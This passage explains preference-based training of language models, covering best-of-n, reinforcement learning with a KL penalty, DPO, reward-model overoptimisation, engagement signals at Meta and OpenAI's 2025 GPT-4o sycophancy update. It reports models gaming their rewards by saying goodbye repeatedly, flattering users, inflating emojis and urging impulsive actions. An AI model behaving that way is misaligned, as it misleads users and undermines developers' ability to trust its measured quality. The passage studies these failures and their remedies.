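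### Training the model on its own best answers

A developer can generate the extra answers during training, so that users don't have to wait for them. The language model writes n answers to each training prompt, and the reward model picks the best. The developer then trains the language model to imitate those answers, just as it earlier learned from worked examples. Afterwards it writes one answer per question, using the normal amount of compute. This suits developers who want a simple, stable procedure and already have the tools for training on examples.

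Plain imitation trains only on the winning answers. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) describes BoNBoN, which imitates the best of the n answers and also trains on the contrast between the best and the worst. According to the paper, the quality is comparable to best-of-n without the extra computation at answer time.

Neither version can select an answer that the model never writes. If a very good answer turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of sixteen will include it 1.6% of the time. Repeating the process can help, because each round starts from a model that writes good answers more often.

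### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning uses bad answers as well as good ones. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers now use, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains. Suppose four answers score 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.7. They differ from their average of 1.3 by +0.8, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The algorithm makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable, with larger changes for larger differences. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

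Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, usually trains an additional model to estimate the expected score instead of using a group average. Both algorithms limit the size of each step. For example, once a token's probability has risen by 20%, the algorithm may give no further credit for raising it in that step.

Without some restraint, training would keep moving probability towards whatever scores highest. Developers therefore have the algorithm maximise

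average score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. In practice, the software can subtract β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of each answer. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was originally, it loses 0.46 points.

Reinforcement learning is the most expensive of the methods, because the developer has to keep generating and scoring answers throughout training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, advises developers to choose PPO only if they can afford four to eight times the training cost. It recommends PPO when the recorded comparisons cover too few kinds of answer and the model needs to explore beyond them.

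### What the penalty does to a mild majority

The penalised problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible probabilities are

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times e^(r(y)/β). To see why this is the best choice, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and put this in place of the score. The quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of the model from π*. Training can't change β ln Z, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the model matches π*.

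Suppose the model at first writes answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher, which means that 73% of raters prefer A. The model can end up favouring A more strongly than the raters do. If β is 0.5, the odds of A over B become e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1, and the model writes A 88% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model writes A over 99.99% of the time.

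*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) combines this solution with the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model would write A if both answers were equally likely before training.

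| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, if raters prefer one answer to another by 55 to 45, a model at the ideal solution gives the preferred answer most or nearly all of the time. A different sample of raters might well reverse such a narrow preference. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but it moves toward it.

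Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for this loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average score causes the loss, and that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports this second view, since the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability as β approaches zero. But Slocum and colleagues are right that β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they resemble the original model's.

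They propose a separate setting for each job. With α controlling variety, the solution is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α). If α is 1 and both answers start out equally likely, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 80% of the time. In practice, they got the best results with less variety than that. Quality fell as variety rose, possibly because some of the minority votes were mistakes. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement was noise.

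The penalty can also preserve tendencies that raters dislike. Suppose the original model gives answer B 99% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer answer A. Ideal training with β at 1 raises A's share only from 1% to 1.5%, and even with β at 0.1 the share reaches only 37%. Such imbalances in the original model are common, according to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). A model often gives two answers to the same prompt very different probabilities, especially when one is much longer.

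### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. The rearranged formula expresses each answer's score in terms of the model's own probabilities. The term β ln Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so DPO puts the right-hand side into the usual loss, with the winning answer as A and the losing one as B, and adjusts the language model until its probabilities fit the recorded votes. The language model itself then serves as the reward model, and its implied score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one.

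Suppose β is 0.1 and 80% of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry gap is then 1.39, and to match it the model has to multiply the odds of A over B by e^13.9, or about a million. A change this large can come from small changes to each token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each answer has 100 tokens, the model only has to make every token in A about 7% more probable and every token in B about 7% less probable.

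DPO doesn't need to generate or score new answers, so it takes much less computation than reinforcement learning. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites this as the reason DPO is the most widely adopted method of training on preferences. It suits a developer who has many good comparisons covering a wide range of answers. Its weakness is that the comparisons may involve answers that another model wrote, or that the model being trained no longer writes.

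Shirali and colleagues proved that DPO, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda count when it has unlimited data. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that this may not hold if the developer over-represents longer or more controversial answers, or if different groups of raters judge different pairs.

### What happened when researchers compared the methods

The quality of the comparisons can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites an experiment in which better data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. Variants of DPO can also perform similarly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) applied several of them to the same Llama model, and all of them improved it. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses realistic requests, the paper's own variant had a win rate of 25.2% and ordinary DPO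 had 24.6%. The gap was wider on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, where the paper's variant had 32.6% and ordinary DPO had 28.9%.

Training on fresh answers made a larger difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, with versions that collected new answers from the model during training. These versions did much better, both on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. DPO with fresh answers also did slightly better than GRPO. *Humanline* (2025) cites the opposite experiment, in which PPO trained on fixed data did about as well as ordinary DPO.

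Together, these results suggest that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on fresh answers. A developer can get the same benefit by using fresh answers with DPO, but someone or something must judge them, and *Humanline* notes that training on them takes more time and computing power and is less stable.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a reward model to DPO in theory, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can capture people's preferences but the language model is too limited to behave ideally, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO, and fresh answers don't remove the difference. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't use a reward model. Developers may well be in the second situation, since OpenAI used a reward model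 with 6 billion parameters to train the largest version of InstructGPT, which had 175 billion.

A separate reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of an answer's d features affect its score. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model designed to look for a few important features can have an error of about k ln(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring the constants in both formulas. They chose the task to show this difference, which would be smaller if most features mattered.

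### When the score rises and the answers get worse

All these methods can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general account of how this starts. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning reweight the original model's answers in favour of those with high scores, and a larger n or a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If a fault is more common among high-scoring answers than among the rest, stronger reweighting makes it more common in the output.

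The decline in quality happens when steering produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and a pattern the model learned there, such as longer answers being better, stops holding. Random errors in the scores are not enough to cause it. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, so quality still rises with the score, but half as fast.

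Measuring the decline with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then steered a language model towards a proxy's scores and tracked the gold score.

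The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient *a* describes the early improvement and *b* the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain returns to zero at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

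Proxies with more parameters led to a smaller decline, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from steering because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to the other. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

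The experiment also leaves out human error. The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, and its choices were correct by definition. Real raters sometimes choose the worse answer, so a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly can still score a worse answer higher.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices to measure quality and found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fit DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality can start to fall before the model has seen all the training data once.

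### More judgements, larger reward models and ensembles

Collecting more comparisons delays the decline, but each addition helps less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to any one prompt. If p is 1%, the limit the data imposes rises by only 84% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

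Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each number of comparisons, M, they generated up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the gold score at the best value of n. With the smallest proxy, this peak closely followed the square root of ln M, which explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57%. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, and when random noise changed a third of the labels. They have yet to test the idea on human judgements or on a model trained with reinforcement learning.

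Using a larger reward model also helps, as Gao and colleagues found and later work confirmed. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that this isn't always practical, because developers usually build reward models from language models that were already expensive to train.

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) reduces error less when the models make the same mistakes. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, 60% of the variance remains, and adding more models at that correlation cannot bring it below 50%.

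In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used up to five reward models to choose among them. Choosing by the average score of all five models yielded a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single reward model typically did. Averaging also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. None of the several more elaborate ways of combining scores that they tried reliably yielded more correct answers than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so there were few correct answers to find.

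They also proved that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share, because changing the shared error and the true quality by opposite amounts leaves every score the same. A developer needs outside evidence, such as new human votes or an answer key, to detect such an error.

### Fresh judgements on the steered model's answers

Fresh judgements provide that kind of evidence about the answers the model writes now. In each round, the developer collects comparisons on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model and steers again. If *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve predicts that dividing the same total movement among *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four.

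Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters again stood in for people. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, each restarted from the original model, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

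Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this may be because it had four times as much data by the fourth round. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons had no more data than the first one and still did much better, so the freshness of the comparisons also seems to help.

Restarting from the original language model in each round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, the model failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when they had 70 million parameters, but with 160 million it came close to the results of pooling all the data. These models are tiny by current standards, so the order of the methods is more likely to hold for larger models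 than the exact numbers are.

### Combining several scores

Developers often want answers that score well on more than one quality, and the simplest method is to add up weighted scores. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while answer B scores 1 for both. With equal weights of 0.5, B has the higher total, 1 to 0.5. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, A has the higher total, 1.4 to 1. The weights set how much safety the developer would give up for a point of helpfulness. Meta has used such weights to include users' heart reactions.

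Scores from different reward models need a common scale before their weights can be compared. If safety scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights will make the combined score depend almost entirely on safety. The weights also interact with the penalty, because the solution depends on each weight divided by β. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who adds a second score without reducing the weight of the first may steer the model more strongly than intended.

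With a weighted sum, a high enough score on one quality can make up for any failure on another. This can be prevented by rewarding one quality only when the output meets a condition on another. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a model that compares two answers and writes a critique of them. The model gets −1 if its output has the wrong format and 0 if it chooses the wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, it gets 1, plus a bonus if its critique matches a person's, so a good critique can't make up for a wrong choice. They added the bonus because 20–30% of the correct choices by existing models came with flawed critiques.

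A developer can also set a limit, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which trains a separate score for helpfulness and treats safety as a constraint. Developers can enforce a limit by adjusting the weight on safety during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model is well within it. They then have to choose an acceptable level of safety, which is often easier than deciding how many points of helpfulness safety is worth. But a limit on average safety still permits a few terrible answers. With best-of-n, the software can instead discard every answer below a safety threshold and pick the most helpful of those that remain.

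All these methods assume that people can judge each quality separately. Stanford's chapter notes that this assumption often fails, for example when a very helpful answer necessarily carries some risk. Someone might accept that risk from a detailed answer about medication but not from a vague one, and no fixed weight on safety would capture that preference.

### Choosing where to stop

The reward model's score usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so a developer can't rely on it to decide when to stop. The twelfth version of Meta's chat characters, for example, was a steered model that failed in use. It is safer to save copies of the model at regular intervals and ask people to compare each copy's answers with the original model's. The developer then keeps the copy with the highest win rate, even if later ones have better scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)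 recommends adding safety tests, checks on the predicted probabilities, and prompts designed to expose faults.

Human comparisons are too slow to run at every step, so developers also need warning signs they can check more often. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests tracking the KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons and the answers with extreme scores. Reading those answers is a quick way to spot a trick the model has learned, such as ending every reply with a compliment. For DPO, the book also recommends watching the probabilities of the winning and losing answers, because the gap between them can widen even while both are falling.

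Aouad and colleagues' result gives a rough starting point of ln(pM) for the KL limit, which is about 8 with 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%. Nobody knows the true value of p, but making it ten times larger raises the limit by only 2.3. The formula leaves out constant factors, though, and Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning reach their peaks at very different KL divergences, so people's votes should decide the final limit.

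Those votes are noisy too. Suppose ten saved copies all have a true win rate of 60%, and the developer measures each with 200 independent votes. The typical error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the copy with the highest measured win rate will, on average, appear to win about 65% of its comparisons. Choosing the highest win rate exaggerates quality for the same reason that choosing the highest of ten noisy scores does. To find out how good the chosen copy is, the developer needs new votes on prompts that were not used to choose it.

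## Learning from users' reactions in a live product

Collecting new human judgements for every version of a model soon becomes expensive. Users of a live product provide evidence for free when they press a thumbs-up or a heart, ask for another answer, send another message or leave. Each of these reactions is a user signal.

### What a reaction records

Users know what they wanted. A paid rater judging a cover letter isn't applying for the job, and may not notice that the letter leaves out the one thing the employer asked for. Users also far outnumber raters. According to Wall Street Journal passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses to choose between millions of times a day. A million comparisons would cost $100,000 at ten cents each, the lowest price the Skywork team reported.

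Most users never react, though, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes why their silence is hard to use. A satisfied user may not bother to copy an answer or press a button, so the lack of a reaction doesn't mean disapproval. Some answers are also more likely than others to prompt a reaction, whatever their quality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain answer about tax satisfies 90% of users, and one in 1,000 of the satisfied users leaves a heart. A cheerful goodbye satisfies only 60%, but three in 1,000 of them leave a heart. The tax answer gets a heart 0.09% of the time and the goodbye 0.18%, so a reward model that predicts hearts will score the goodbye higher. Dividing each rate by the share of satisfied users who react would rank the tax answer higher, but the developer sees only the hearts and has to guess that share. Standard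 methods for learning without definite negative examples often assume that the share is the same for every answer.

A follow-up message is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the answer was interesting or that it missed the point. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two public collections of chat logs to test whether the content of such messages is useful for training. They trained models on what users had asked for, such as a clarification, as well as on whether users seemed pleased. This improved results on a test of short questions but not on one of longer and more complex questions.

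### Hearts on Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on messages in Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users have to press and hold a message to pick the heart, and only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. If a user's rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. If half of users normally return, that would raise the share to about 52%. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up was linked to 5% higher odds, and in the rate of thumbs-down to 7% lower odds. The analysis allowed for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. But someone who already likes chatbots may both leave hearts and come back,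 so earning more hearts would not necessarily keep more people.

The researchers collected a million messages, deliberately oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the total. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability *p* that a message would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. The loss is −ln *p* for a message with a heart and −ln(1 − *p*) for one without. The oversampling multiplies the predicted odds by about 111, so *p* overestimates the actual probability of a heart, but it doesn't change how the messages rank.

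The reward model learned from messages in unrelated conversations, whereas raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons. Accuracy fell by only about 3%.

The reward model also did well on past data. It scored a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time. For ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot model, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Ten versions is a small sample, but the true correlation is probably above 0.8. Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the result supports using the score to compare ordinary updates but is much weaker evidence about a model trained to raise it.

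Han and colleagues then steered a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. They compared the three models in an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to different versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
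|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 for the smaller gain and 1,280 for the larger. The larger gain is much more certain. The 95% interval for the smaller one runs from just under 1% to 19%, and it treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

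The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% with a weight of 0.1 and by 16% with a weight of 0.3, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between scores matter. If the gap in scores were the same on every prompt, the model with a weight of 0.1 would beat the unsteered model on helpfulness in about 48% of comparisons, and the model with a weight of 0.3 would do so in about 44%.

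The farewells came from a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both steered models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score) only at the higher weight. Yet the lower weight had already nearly tripled farewells, and the model trained with it once answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." A count of the most common phrases in messages with hearts would have pointed to the problem before training began. The developers could then have tracked those phrases in each saved copy of the model.

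The increase in farewells explains little of the rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" still received hearts at twice the usual rate, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise hearts by only about 2%. The rest of the rise probably came from a warmer tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

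The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it useful only for tone and style. They suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. That would still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project aimed at engagement openly. Nie and colleagues developed fifteen versions of the model behind characters that users create and share, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each version went through the same cycle:

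1. **Collection.** The team gathers conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. At least 10% must be the opening of a conversation, and no character can supply more than 3%. Trained raters then compare replies.
2. **Scoring.** The team retrains its reward models on these comparisons, and trains other models to predict user signals.
3. **Training.** The chat model learns to imitate the highest-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation then makes small fixes to safety and style, and reinforcement learning pushes the score up further.
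4. **Testing.** After offline checks, the new version and the old one each typically go to 10% of users for seven days.

The weekly tests had two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a person used the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Depth alone can mislead because it rises when light users leave. If five people send 20 messages each and five others send two each, the average is 11. Without the five light users, it is 20.

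Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the improvement across versions came from pictures rather than better text. Letting users request pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. Version 10, in which characters also sent pictures unasked, added a further 2.1%, though it included other changes that contributed.

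Fresh data mattered a great deal. A reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 predicted raters' choices 72.5% of the time on its newest batch of existing conversations, but only 57.2% on the batch from 18 October. In a separate A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than using prompts from older versions.

Version 12 was the failure. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, whereas successful versions had usually won on 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, from testers and staff, its win rate was only 43.7%, so the older version looked better. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation.

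Meta could calculate both win rates before users saw the new model, so the team could have stopped the release because of the gap between them. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Afterwards the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and the next three versions restored the upward trend. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65% win rate corresponds to an average score gap of about 0.6, whereas version 12 had reached about 0.9. The ceiling is a rule of thumb based on only one clear failure, and a very good update might exceed it through real improvement. The gap between the two win rates seems a more informative warning than a breach of the ceiling.

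Removing a known bias from the score does not always keep it out of the replies. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean up the training prompts as well.

Nie and colleagues also tried to predict several user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these predictions unsafe as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but may give one to the final answer, so the reward model learns to score long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. This pattern led to the farewells on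 Meta AI.

The mix of conversations also introduces bias. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a reward model can predict reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. The last bias is that a reaction may reflect satisfaction with earlier messages, so a user who has enjoyed the previous twenty replies may reward a dull one.

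The team therefore used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores when choosing replies for the model to imitate. This limits how strongly training optimizes for these signals, but it does not always prevent unwanted behavior. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, and after about 10,000 steps their model said goodbye too often.

Training for engaging conversation made the model worse in other ways. The table compares version 7, the last before launch, with the ordinary Llama model of the same size.

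| Test | Llama 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 46.7% | 39.3% |

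Public users had not yet used version 7, so their reactions can't have caused these losses. The more likely cause is training that concentrated on chat. Few people ask a fictional character to write code, but anyone who asks one for a fact still needs the right answer.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what pleased them rather than what was true or useful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the model told one user that their mocking proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged impulsive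 actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions the following Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI steers its models with a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

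In an invented example, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 1.0. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the honest one scores higher on the main signal.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially likely to favour flattery because the person judging the answer also wrote the prompt, as the newsletter Interconnects noted about the update. For example, a user may well mark down criticism of their own business plan that a paid rater can read calmly.

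According to the Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli quotes, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on the responses people preferred in ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. Early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Their success with users encouraged engineers to keep using such signals, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

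The A/B tests of the April update looked good, partly because of what they measured. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a test that counted thumbs-up ratings was unlikely to show that they were the wrong goal. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. A short trial also gives people little time to tire of praise. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

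The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had noticed a problem before the launch. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers found the behaviour slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released the update because the measurements looked good, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

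OpenAI did not require the model to pass a test for sycophancy before release, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same set of poor plans and false beliefs and checked how often each agreed. The result would not have depended on whether users enjoyed the replies.

### Whether the changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to offer some users an early trial.

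The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version, from March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

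Better evidence of progress came in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

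These are large falls, and the live results matter more than the offline ones because they come from ordinary conversations. But OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so it may have learned to avoid the flattery the scorer detects while keeping subtler kinds. The live figures were also preliminary, and they are relative reductions, so the actual rates are unknown.

On a related problem, psychiatrists at Stanford working with Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), this cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The addendum also introduced OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance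 on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests cover some of the worst consequences of a model that is too agreeable, but a model that passes them could still overpraise a business plan.

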